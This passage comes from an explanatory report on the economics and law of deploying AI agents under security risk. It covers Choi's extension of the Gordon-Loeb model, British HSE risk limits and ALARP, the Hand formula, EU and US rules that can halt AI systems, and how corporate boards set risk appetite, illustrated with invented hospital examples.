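The probability of a breach is then 1/√(λθ) at any scale of deployment, because the firm increases security in proportion to deployment. Each unit of deployment costs √(λθ) − 1 in security and √(λθ) in remaining expected loss, for a total of 2√(λθ) − 1. The same formula gives the lowest total in the $10 million example, 2√5 − 1, or about 3.47.

The firm then sets the benefit against that cost. The first unit of deployment brings in almost θ + μ, and each later one brings in less because reorganizing the work gets harder. When λθ is above 1, the best deployment is:

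α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

It falls to zero once 2√(λθ) is at least θ + μ + 1, because even the system's most valuable use would then not cover its own security costs and losses.

Choi mostly studies firms whose loss index is below μ + 1, a condition that guarantees some deployment at every level of capability. Above that limit, the formula doesn't always lead to refusal. A firm with a readiness of 2 and a loss index of 4 should refuse any system with a capability between 1 and 9, but it can profitably deploy a weaker or stronger one.

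### Why a more capable system can be worth deploying less

A small increase in capability (θ) raises the benefit of each unit of deployment by the same amount, and raises the cost of security and losses by √(λ/θ) times that amount, where λ is the loss index. If the loss index is greater than both 1 and the capability, the cost rises faster than the benefit, so the firm should deploy less. Choi calls this the deployment paradox.

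In the hospital, an AI system that only drafts replies can do little damage if an attacker hijacks it. A better system saves more time because staff let it change records and write to other clinics, but an attacker who controls it can do those things too. At high levels of capability, the benefit grows faster than the cost of security, because the benefit is proportional to capability while the cost grows only with its square root.

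The paradox depends entirely on the link between capability and authority. Choi shows that it disappears if authority stays the same as capability improves.

Choi's illustrative figures for healthcare set capability, readiness and the loss index at 2 each. If breaches cost nothing, the hospital would deploy 4 units. With breaches, each unit costs 1 in security and 2 in remaining expected loss, for a total of 3 out of the 4 it can bring in, so the best deployment falls to 1 unit. The 50% probability of a breach applies only to the systems the AI newly exposes, not to the hospital as a whole.

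An organization can also use the model to compare an upgrade with an older system. With a capability of 0.5, the hospital would set deployment at 1.5, spend nothing on AI security and gain a value of 1.13. Moving to a capability of 2 cuts that value to 0.50, so the hospital is better off keeping the old system. The new system would need a capability above 4.5, nine times the old one's, for the upgrade to increase the value. Choi calls this the "sandboxing trap".

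The result would be very different if the hospital could install the new system with only the old one's authority. The same formulas would then give a best deployment of 3 and a value of 4.50. These figures are probably too optimistic, because they assume the hospital would keep the full benefit of the better system, but some of that benefit comes from the authority itself. Still, the comparison suggests that the hospital should look at what the agent is allowed to do before concluding that it is too expensive to secure.

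### Adding external harm

The calculation so far counts only the organization's own losses. Suppose the $10 million breach would also cost other people $10 million. An organization that counted both losses would spend $2.16 million on security and go ahead only if the deployment's benefit were at least $5.32 million. If it ignored outsiders' losses, it would go ahead for a benefit of $3.47 million. It would then profit from a deployment worth $5 million, even though the total cost, including the cost to outsiders, would exceed the benefit.

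Gordon and co-authors later added external harm to the original model. They found that the best security spending for society exceeds the best spending for the firm by at most 37% of the expected external loss, according to the literature review in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024). An organization can use this limit, like the original one, to decide how much security to buy, but not whether to deploy.

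Choi's model covers both decisions. It expresses external harm as a multiple, e, of the firm's own loss. If a social planner controlled both deployment and security, the calculation would be the same as the firm's with the loss index multiplied by 1 + e. If a regulator could limit deployment but the firm still chose its own security budget, the best deployment, for λθ above 1, would be:

θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ)

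The regulator has to restrict deployment more tightly than the planner would, because the firm will buy only as much security as serves its own interests.

For healthcare, Choi sets e at 1.5, meaning a breach does 1.5 times as much damage outside the hospital as inside it. The best deployment under either arrangement is zero. A hospital left to itself would deploy 1 and make a profit of 0.50, while patients and others would bear an expected loss of 3. Financial firms, with an e of 1, would cut deployment from 1.84 to 0.26 under the regulator.

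Choi assumed the value of 1.5 rather than measuring it, but the healthcare result also holds at lower values. With the other healthcare figures unchanged, the regulator's best deployment falls to zero once external harm reaches half the hospital's own loss, and the planner's falls to zero at a little over half. A wrong entry in an allergy record could easily hurt the patient more than the hospital, so the assumption seems reasonable for this kind of agent.

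### How much weight the hospital figures can bear

Choi presents the figures as illustrations, not estimates of how much AI any industry should use. The loss index comes from IBM's 2024 report on the cost of data breaches. Choi set the global average of $4.88 million equal to 1, which gave healthcare, at $9.77 million, an index of 2.

That choice of scale affects the answer because the paradox can occur only when the index is above 1. If Choi had set the healthcare average to 1 instead, the hospital would deploy 2.17 and accept the upgrade under the same formulas. Choi acknowledges that the thresholds depend on the scale, and argues only that the paradox occurs over some range, not that the range begins or ends at a particular point.

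IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, based on 602 organizations, and the healthcare average at $6.64 million, so the index would now be about 1.33. At that level, the hospital would deploy 1.74 instead of 1. It would still narrowly reject the upgrade, since its value would fall from 1.68 to 1.51. With Choi's assumption about external harm, the best deployment would still be zero.

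All 602 organizations in the survey had suffered a breach, so it gives a rough idea of what a breach costs but not of how likely one is. Calculating an expected loss requires both. Gordon and Loeb conceded that no simple procedure exists for finding the probabilities. Finding them is even harder for AI agents because the methods for testing agents are immature.

The assumption that authority grows with capability also lacks direct evidence. According to Choi, no dataset records how much authority organizations give AI systems of different capabilities. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. That makes weak controls plausible, but it doesn't show that organizations give more capable agents more authority. Choi says the paradox would not hold for organizations with high potential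 losses and weak controls if they deployed more AI as it improved, with no drop or pause.

The model also leaves out factors that would change the answer in different directions. It has no competitors, but a real firm may adopt a system that lowers its value because its competitors have done so. The attacker doesn't respond to the firm's choices, and Choi expects a responsive attacker would widen the range where the paradox occurs. On the other side, the model leaves out AI's ability to improve security. IBM found that companies using AI and automation in their security operations had breach costs almost $2 million lower on average, though such companies may also be better run in other ways.

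A hospital can use Choi's formulas to identify what it needs to estimate, including how much more damage the agent could do with each additional permission, but it shouldn't copy Choi's numbers into its business case.

### Rare, very large losses

Expected loss is an average, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. *Optimal security investment* (Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti, 2014) cites a survey in which the average data breach cost $5.4 million. It also notes that a single breach in 2007 cost the retailer TJX more than $250 million, about 46 times as much.

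Suppose that 99 breaches in every 100 cost $3 million and the other costs $250 million. The true average is $5.47 million. An analyst who collects 20 cases has an 82% chance of finding no large breach, and would then report an average of $3 million. If the sample includes one, the average rises to $15.35 million. Most analysts would therefore underestimate the expected loss, and the rest would greatly overestimate it.

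A larger survey is more likely to include rare breaches, but it can still miss even rarer ones that substantially raise the average cost. If one breach in 10,000 cost $25 billion, such breaches would add $2.5 million to the true average, but a survey of 602 breaches would have only about a 6% chance of including one. Past averages are an even weaker guide to the worst possible losses from new kinds of AI agent, which have little history.

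Even a correct expected loss can be misleading, because it doesn't show whether the organization could survive the loss if it happened. A 50% chance of losing $10 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $5 billion both have an expected loss of $5 million, so a risk-neutral calculation treats them alike. But a hospital with $50 million in assets would survive losing $10 million and would not survive losing $5 billion.

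The second risk could even look smaller in the hospital's own accounts. The hospital cannot lose more than the $50 million it has, so its own expected loss from the $5 billion event is only $50,000. Patients, creditors and anyone else the breach harmed would bear the rest. An organization that counts only its own potential losses will therefore tend to underestimate risks that are too large for it to pay for.

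Losses may also come close together, so that an organization has to bear a second loss before it has recovered from the first. Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period and a single threat. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to clustered attacks.

Gordon and Loeb explicitly excluded catastrophes by assuming that the loss stays below some very large amount, because above it a decision-maker would rather pay the expected loss for certain than take the gamble. They wrote that the best security budget would be higher for a risk-averse firm. Choi likewise notes that such a firm would count variable losses as an additional cost. Neither model quantifies how much more caution a potentially ruinous loss deserves.

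An organization that cannot estimate its average loss from a breach can instead calculate how large a loss would make the deployment not worth having. With the breach probability from the earlier example, a deployment worth $5 million breaks even when a breach costs $18 million. The hospital's managers may not know what the average breach of a new agent would cost, but they can probably judge whether one could cost more than $18 million. This figure depends on the assumed breach probability, so they should repeat the calculation with a higher one. If a breach were twice as likely at every level of security spending, the break-even loss would fall to $9 million.

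## When is cost not allowed to settle the question?

In the calculations of Gordon and Loeb and of Choi, a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk. Some laws instead limit the risk an organization may impose on people. An organization that cannot get below the limit has to stop, however valuable the activity is and however much the safeguards cost. British safety law is the best-developed example. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, published its approach for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other industries.

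### Britain's limits on risk

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. A risk in the unacceptable region rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the organization can change the activity to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A risk in the broadly acceptable region is so small that HSE does not usually ask for further action to reduce it. The tolerable region lies between these two. Society puts up with a risk in this region to gain a benefit, provided the organization keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

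For risks of death, HSE suggests where the boundaries lie:

- For a worker, a risk above 1 in 1,000 per year is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases.
- For a member of the public on whom somebody else imposes the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year.
- For an accident at a major industrial site that would kill 50 or more people, it is 1 in 5,000 per year.
- For workers and the public alike, a risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable.

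HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the limits rarely constrain decisions. In 1999/2000, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work, far below the limit for workers. Outright bans are also rare. One covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose physical properties make exposure very hard to control, and another covers pottery glazes containing raw lead. Manufacturers had alternatives to both substances, and regulators took that into account when they kept the bans. So even in these cases, the low cost of doing without the substance seems to have made refusal easier.

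### Edwards and gross disproportion

Cost counts in the tolerable region, but the law weights the comparison toward safety. The English Court of Appeal set this rule in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, after an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make every such roadway secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the owner could escape liability only by proving that securing the roadway was not "reasonably practicable". The Board argued that shoring it up would have been prohibitively expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*.

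Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that under this rule an organization must buy a safeguard unless it can show gross disproportion, so a safeguard can be compulsory even when it costs more than the harm it prevents.

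Neither the courts nor HSE has a formula for "gross", but inspectors have a rule of thumb in which they divide the cost of a safeguard by the value of preventing the deaths it would avert, at about £1 million each. According to *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of major hazards, a ratio of 1 or even 2 does not justify leaving a safeguard out, however small the risk. At the boundary of the unacceptable region, the ratio must be at least 10 to justify leaving it out. Nuclear inspectors have started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and from 2 to 10 for risks to the public.

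*Legislation and proportionality*, an article in SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which HSE enforces. HSE's weighting may therefore have a weaker legal basis than its guidance suggests.

Inspectors seldom need these ratios, because they can usually compare an organization's safeguards with established good practice. HSE expects organizations to return to first principles when a technology is too new for good practice to exist, as is probably the case for AI agents.

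### One system, two answers

Suppose a group of British hospitals is considering an agent that edits patient records. It would save £700,000 a year before subtracting the costs of security and harm. The group has 1,000 patients with severe drug allergies, and an attacker could trick the agent into deleting their allergy warnings. All the figures are invented except the value of £1 million for each death prevented. HSE designed its limits for industrial hazards, so the example uses HSE's method but does not describe the law on hospital software.

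| Safeguard | Cost per year | Yearly risk of death for each allergic patient | Expected deaths per year | Net value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.20 | £500,000 |
| Staff check a sample of changes | £300,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 0.08 | £320,000 |
| Pharmacists check every change | £700,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.02 | −£20,000 |

Plain cost-benefit analysis favors running the agent with no safeguards, even though it counts the patients' deaths in full. The problem is therefore not that the hospitals have ignored external harm.

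Under HSE's approach, the hospitals may not run the unprotected agent, because a risk of 1 in 5,000 exceeds the limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. Checking a sample of changes brings the risk just inside the tolerable region, but the hospitals must then consider checking every change. That would cost another £400,000 and prevent a further 0.06 deaths a year, worth £60,000. The cost is nearly seven times the benefit, but this close to the limit it would have to be about 10 times the benefit to be grossly disproportionate. The hospitals must therefore check every change, and since the agent would then lose £20,000 a year, they should decline it.

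Doubling the value of a death prevented to £2 million changes neither answer, but an error in the estimated risk could change one of them. HSE warns its inspectors that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If each risk in the table were a tenth as large, the unprotected agent would be well inside the tolerable region. Sample checks would cost 25 times the value of the harm they prevented and full checks nearly 39 times, so the hospitals could probably run the agent without either.

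Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI agent even that precisely. When an event's likelihood is very uncertain, HSE assumes it will happen and focuses on the consequences. The hospitals would therefore assume that an attack will succeed and ask what the agent could then do to the records.

### The American formula

US negligence law has a well-known rule much closer to plain cost-benefit analysis. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit appeals case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. A tug's crew had adjusted the barge's lines badly, and it drifted into a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

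Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was also at fault. He wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

The right-hand side is the expected loss. Hand reasoned, without putting numbers into the formula, that crews were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbor, so it was fair to require an attendant on board during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

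The hospitals would probably not be negligent under this formula for running the unprotected agent. Sample checks would cost £300,000 and prevent £120,000 of expected harm, and full checks would cost £700,000 and prevent £180,000. Declining the agent could also count as a precaution, but the hospitals would give up £700,000 to prevent £200,000 of harm. Hand's formula counts external harm in deciding fault, because L includes injuries to other people. But if the court finds no negligence, the injured patient or the family bears the loss.

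HSE can also act before a hazard has hurt anyone, whereas a negligence suit follows an injury and usually ends in damages.

### Is "we could not afford it" ever a defense?

In Britain, HSE states that an organization's ability to afford a safeguard "is not a legitimate factor in the assessment of costs", because every organization should face the same requirements. A small rural hospital must therefore meet the same standard as a large hospital group. Hand's formula likewise has no term for the owner's finances.

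The value of a deployment doesn't justify skipping safeguards either. If the safeguards would cost more than an agent is worth to a hospital, the hospital has a reason to decline the agent, not to run it without them. Under the Edwards rule, the hospital compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent, not with the agent's profit.

An organization can justify omitting a safeguard by proving that its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This can be easier to prove for old equipment. HSE accepts that upgrading an existing plant to the standard of a new one may not be reasonably practicable, although it may still require a partial upgrade. A hospital with an ageing records system could make a similar argument about the cost of rebuilding it, but only if the remaining risk to patients was tolerable. If no safeguard can bring the risk below the limit,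 regardless of price, the activity has to stop.

EU law on AI treats small companies in much the same way. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, a developer's quality management should be proportionate to its size, but the developer must still provide the required level of protection. Governments must consider the economic viability of smaller companies when they set penalties. A struggling developer may therefore get simpler paperwork and a smaller fine, but it still cannot sell a less safe system.

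### EU rules that can stop an AI system

Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, a date that the Omnibus left unchanged, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But the Omnibus postponed the requirements for "high-risk" AI systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. The hospital's email agent probably belongs to neither group.

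Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, until it "is judged to be acceptable". The developer must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost. Unlike HSE's guidance, the article sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and the developer initially judges what is acceptable.

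Cost may still matter indirectly. Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving users technical information. Prompt injection is probably covered even though nobody knows how to eliminate it, because a developer can reduce the danger by limiting the system's authority. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable residual risk" using the British ALARP principle. If courts agreed, developers could leave out safeguards with grossly disproportionate costs, but probably not safeguards that were merely unprofitable.

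Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance, with protections "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Under the Omnibus, a system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting this cybersecurity requirement if it satisfies certain conditions in that law.

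Deployers have their own duty to stop. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to consider that a high-risk system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions must inform the developer or distributor and the authorities, and "shall suspend the use of that system". EU product law defines such a risk as one beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. The duty has no exception for a deployer that would lose money by stopping. It takes effect on the same postponed dates, according to the European Union's *Article 26*.

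The European Union exempts high-risk systems from these requirements if they reach the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A company selling an older AI product therefore has more freedom than Porsche had under UN Regulation 155, which also applied to existing models. The exemption also gives developers a reason to release a product before the deadline and avoid major changes afterward.

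One EU prohibition already works much like a fixed limit. Since 2 December 2026, a company may not sell an AI system in the EU that foreseeably produces child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" that reliably prevent it. A developer that cannot afford such measures has to withdraw the product or remove the capability. The word "reasonable" may leave some room for argument about cost, but a cheap measure that doesn't reliably prevent this material would not be enough.

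Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which is one that can perform many kinds of tasks. The Commission's AI Office has had its enforcement powers since August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and would request a withdrawal only in serious cases.

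The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to define in advance which systemic risks they will accept. Systemic risks are the large-scale harms that the most advanced models could cause. A developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds these risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must reduce them before continuing, which may mean adding safeguards, restricting the model or taking it off the market. The code makes no exception for a safeguard that costs too much, but signing is voluntary and the developer chooses the criteria.

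### US rules that can stop an AI system

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which required federal agencies to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI within a year. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, continuing monitoring and human oversight. An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

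An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Lack of money is not one of the listed grounds, but cost could still influence the decision, because an agency might argue that it could not both pay for the practice and keep a critical service running.

NIST advises organizations to stop when an AI system's risks are unacceptable. This advice is in its AI Risk Management Framework, which applies more widely but is voluntary. The framework mentions imminent harm and catastrophic risks as well as harm that is already occurring. NIST does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, so each organization that adopts the framework has to set its own limit.

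### Are fixed limits arbitrary?

Critics can fairly say that little evidence supports these numbers. HSE based its limit for accidents that kill 50 people on a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks government ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. No evidence shows that a risk of 1 in 9,000 is wrong and a risk of 1 in 11,000 is not. Industry also widely uses HSE's document, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, although HSE wrote it mainly to explain its own decisions, not to guide companies.

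HSE acknowledges that a fixed limit can push analysts toward unrealistic worst cases and lead to safeguards with disproportionate costs. A limit can also lead to more deaths. If the hospitals in the example spent their £700,000 on care that prevented one death for every £1 million, they would save 0.7 lives a year, while the unprotected agent would be expected to cause 0.2 deaths. The clerks make mistakes too, and a rule that covers only the agent's errors could preserve the more dangerous way of working. The hospitals should at least compare the agent's risks with the clerks' before they refuse to deploy it.

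The main reply is that the people at risk did not consent to the trade. The allergic patients did not agree to let an agent edit their records, and most would not know it existed. The hospitals receive the savings, and any patients saved by the extra spending would mostly be different people. Adding everyone's gains and losses together hides this. HSE's case for a fixed limit starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and its limit for members of the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers.

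That reply is strongest for death and serious injury, and weaker when the organization can fully repair the harm, for example by refunding a fraudulent payment. Consent also cannot be an absolute requirement, because a hospital that needed every patient's permission for every risk could not operate. Nobody asks patients to approve the clerks' error rate, for example.

If people have not consented to a risk, there should be a limit on how much of it an organization may impose on them for its own benefit. Their lack of consent does not determine what the limit should be, but it does suggest that the organization that profits should not set it. HSE's limits largely meet that condition. Under Article 9 and the code of practice, however, the developer first judges what risk is acceptable, so outsiders' protection depends heavily on whether regulators are willing to overrule the developer.

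## How do boards decide how much risk to accept?

Where the law sets no limit, an organization has to decide for itself how much risk to accept. In theory, its board sets a limit before any project comes up, so the hospital's managers would already know which risks are too large when a vendor offered them an email agent. But a 2026 survey of directors suggests that most US public companies outside finance have no written limit. The risk they accept seems to depend heavily on budgets, deadlines and the demands of outsiders.

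### The official account

*Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) sets out the most detailed version of this process. It is guidance for large banks and other financial institutions from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. An institution first works out its risk capacity, the most risk it could take before it ran short of capital or cash or failed in its obligations to customers and others. The board of directors then approves a risk appetite within that capacity.

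The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer draft the risk appetite statement and translate it into limits for each part of the business. The Financial Stability Board calls these "risk limits", while other guidance uses the term "risk tolerances". The head of each business line monitors the line's risks against its limits and reports breaches to the chief risk officer. The chief risk officer must promptly tell the board and the chief executive about any breach that could endanger the institution's finances. Internal auditors check whether everyone follows this process.

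The risk appetite statement should include measures of loss that the institution can add up across its business lines. It should also cover risks that are harder to quantify, such as damage to reputation, and take customers' interests into account. The Financial Stability Board warns institutions against setting limits simply by copying competitors or adopting the regulatory minimum.

NIST describes a similar process for cybersecurity in its IR 8286 series on including security risks in an organization's overall risk management. Senior leaders state the risk appetite, managers express it as tolerances, and staff record each risk in a register so that leaders can see the total risk. COSO, a group of US accounting, auditing and finance associations, advises organizations to test their appetite against real decisions and refine it as conditions change, according to the EY Center for Board Matters'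 *Remaking risk oversight*.

### From a sentence to a number

The hospital's board might approve this statement: "We will use new technology to reduce clerical work, but we will accept only a remote chance that a security failure forces us to cut services to patients." The board cannot use it to reject a project until someone decides what "remote" means and how large a loss would force cuts. The figures below are invented.

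The hospital's finance chief calculates that its reserves could cover a loss of $10 million in one year, but that a larger loss would force it to close a ward. The board decides that "remote" means 1% a year, so it will accept at most a 1% chance per year of losing more than $10 million to security failures. Security staff estimate that the hospital's existing systems already account for 0.6%, which leaves 0.4% for anything new.

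The staff estimate a 4% chance per year that an attacker hijacks the email agent. They expect 85% of successful attacks to cost $500,000 and the other 15% to cost $12 million. The agent therefore adds a 0.6% chance a year (4% × 15%) of a loss above $10 million. That brings the total to about 1.2%, so the hospital cannot run the agent as offered.

The agent would have passed a test based only on expected loss. A successful attack would cost $2.225 million on average, which makes the expected loss $89,000 a year, while the agent would save $300,000. The agent exceeds the risk tolerance because of the rare $12 million loss.

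The hospital could pay clerks $400,000 a year to approve every change, which would halve the chance of a hijacking. It could instead spend $50,000 a year to replace an old payroll server, which would cut the existing systems' share of the risk from 0.6% to 0.4%.

| Option | Added cost per year | Yearly chance of losing over $10 million | Net value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $0 | 0.6% | $0 |
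| Agent as offered | $0 | 1.2% | $211,000 |
| Agent, with clerks approving every change | $400,000 | 0.9% | −$144,500 |
| Agent as offered, with the payroll server replaced | $50,000 | 1.0% | $161,000 |

If the hospital considered only safeguards on the agent, it would decline the deployment. The clerks would bring the risk within the tolerance, but they would cost more than the agent saves. Replacing the server makes the deployment acceptable, because the tolerance applies to the hospital's total risk. The Financial Stability Board allows an institution to make this kind of trade, raising one business line's limit after reducing the risk in another.

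The tolerance counts only the hospital's own losses, so it would barely restrict the danger to patients. To protect them, the board would need a separate limit on patient harm, like the one HSE sets for members of the public.

The answer also depends on an estimate that nobody can check well. If the staff had put the chance of a hijacking at 2.5% instead of 4%, the agent would have added only 0.375% and passed. A manager who wants the project has a reason to prefer the lower figure. The Financial Stability Board therefore makes the chief risk officer responsible for monitoring limits independently of the business lines.

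### How many boards write their appetite down?

In the second quarter of 2026, the publisher Corporate Board Member asked 157 directors of US public companies how clearly articulated their company's risk appetite was, using a questionnaire it had developed with the accounting and consulting firm EY. According to the EY Center for Board Matters, 43% said their company had formally articulated and documented its risk appetite, 29% said it was articulated but not documented, and 25% said it was broadly understood. The remaining 3% said none of these applied.

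Without the financial companies, the share of directors who reported a documented risk appetite falls to 30%. Financial companies made up more than a quarter of the sample, so the drop implies that roughly three-quarters of their directors reported one.

In the survey, 58% of directors also said that their board reassesses whether its risk appetite is still suitable, either continuously or as risks evolve. Since only 43% reported a documented appetite, at least 15% of the directors must believe that their board reassesses an appetite the company has not put in writing. Corporate Board Member's *Boards Have More Risk On The Agenda* raises the question of what these boards are reassessing.

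A board may have a meaningful risk appetite without writing it down. Several directors told EY that the conversations needed to define an appetite matter more than the document. Directors who were confident in their board's risk oversight were more likely to report a documented appetite (50% versus 23%), but their confidence is weak evidence that the oversight works. About 80% of directors were fully or mostly confident, yet 42% said the failure of a critical vendor would significantly or severely disrupt their company.

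The sample is small, so the 43% could be off by about eight points even if the respondents were typical. The question was also about risk appetite in general, so a company could say it has a documented appetite without having a figure for security, let alone for AI agents. Fewer companies probably have a number like the hospital's 1%.

EY's interviews show how a board might use a numerical risk limit. One director didn't want to hear "We can't do that because of our policy" and preferred to take the time to challenge the policy. That director would discuss a breach of the limit rather than automatically reject the project. A risk executive at another company recalled that a discussion with the chief risk officer had delayed a product launch until the company could better control the risk. EY doesn't report any board refusing a project outright because of its risk appetite.

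### What directors know about the risk

A board can set a sensible limit on risk only if it understands the risk. *Beyond the Firewall*, *Inexpert Supervision* and several surveys suggest that many boards rely heavily on what their security chiefs tell them, and that these conversations are short.

The research firm IANS combined survey responses from 663 security chiefs in North America with a December 2025 survey of directors. Its *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) found that 95% of security chiefs regularly update their boards, for about 30 minutes at a time. Only 15% help set strategy and 10% influence financial decisions, according to SecurityBrief's *CISOs brief boards often but lack strategic influence* (2026).

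IANS also reported that 82% of directors were satisfied with what they heard about regulatory trends, but 53% wanted better reporting on evolving threats and 47% wanted better reporting on AI-driven risk. Only 17 directors answered that survey (the percentages represent 14, nine and eight people), which is too few to reliably represent American boards.

Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 330 non-executive directors across the Americas, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region in April and May 2025. Only 10% expressed strong confidence in the value of their company's cybersecurity spending. Gartner's headline was that the other 90% "lack a measure of confidence", but that group may include many directors who are fairly confident.

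In the same survey, 71% of boards wanted their companies to take more technology risk, and 57% of directors expected investment in AI to benefit shareholders within two years. Gartner seems to mean the risk of betting on new technology, not the risk of being hacked, but a company that deploys an AI agent takes both. A security chief who recommends declining a deployment may therefore be addressing directors who want the company to move faster on AI and doubt that security spending is worth the money.

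Company filings show which board committees oversee cybersecurity and AI. Niemann, of EY, found that 78% of the Fortune 100 companies in a 2025 review assigned cybersecurity to the audit committee, which traditionally oversees financial reporting. About 40% had assigned AI to at least one committee, up from 11% a year earlier. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) reports that the review covered 80 companies and that 21% of them assigned AI to the audit committee. These disclosures are voluntary, and committee assignments do not show how much risk a committee will accept.

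Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed 20 directors and 18 security executives and consultants for *Inexpert Supervision*. They concluded that directors without security expertise may try hard to provide oversight, but their efforts are mostly symbolic. Most of the experts said such directors ask superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?", or react to an incident in the news. Some boards relied on the security chief to teach them about the risks and even about how to oversee the security chief.

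One director without security expertise met the company's technology and security chiefs every two months to discuss security issues in depth. The technology chief described the meetings as three to four hours of training for the director. At another company, a director with security expertise asked for an independent security review. The security chief said that the company would not otherwise have commissioned the review, and that it forced his team to measure its weaknesses properly.

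Cybersecurity expertise is rare on boards. Lowry and colleagues examined the filings of 1,000 randomly selected US public companies and found that fewer than 15% disclosed a director who had it. Niemann's figure is 86%, but it covers only very large companies and includes those that merely say they are looking for such a director.

The interviews are limited evidence because security experts have an interest in saying that boards need security experts, and Lowry and colleagues did not measure whether expert boards have fewer breaches or accept less risk. Proudfoot and Madnick (2026) also think boards lack expertise and neglect AI's security risks in their enthusiasm for it, but they recommend that directors concentrate on choosing and overseeing strong security executives. That is more practical for a small hospital, which would struggle to recruit an expert director. But directors who follow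 this advice still have to judge the executive's competence, and Lowry and colleagues found that directors without expertise were less able to notice when a security chief filtered a report.

In the hospital example, directors without expertise could still decide how large a loss would be intolerable and how unlikely it should be. They could not easily tell whether the 4% estimate was reasonable, so whoever supplied it would in effect decide whether the agent passed.

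### How an unwritten appetite takes shape

An organization without a written risk appetite still accepts some risk. *Beyond the Firewall* (Learmount, 2026), a Cambridge study produced with the cybersecurity company ISTARI, draws on interviews with 23 security chiefs, directors, regulators and other leaders. Security chiefs described their boards' appetite as "Implicit, never written down". Learmount found that security teams without an explicit tolerance either assume the worst case or protect important data too little. At the hospital, a team that assumed the worst case would reject nearly every agent, while one that protected data too little would approve nearly every agent.

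Boards decide much of the risk they accept when they approve budgets. A board that approves a deployment and its security budget also accepts whatever risk the budget leaves. In the earlier example of a $10 million breach, spending $500,000 on security instead of $1.24 million left the chance of a breach 11 percentage points higher. A board that approved the smaller sum would have accepted that extra risk even if nobody had mentioned it. The security chief may well have seen the difference, but Learmount's interviewees said that security chiefs often attend the discussion without a vote.

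Once the hospital has let one AI system read its email, managers will find it hard to explain why a second system with the same access is unacceptable. Other organizations' choices can also make a deployment hard to refuse, since some of the directors in Lowry and colleagues' study wanted mainly to keep pace with their peers. If several hospitals each adopt an agent because the others have, there may be no hospital among them that has worked out whether the risk is worth taking.

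Many organizations also let a senior manager accept risk by signing an exception when a project cannot meet a security rule. Each exception covers one project, and often nobody adds up the risks. If ten managers each accept an additional 0.1% chance of a loss above $10 million, together they use up the hospital's entire 1%, even though each exception looked small.

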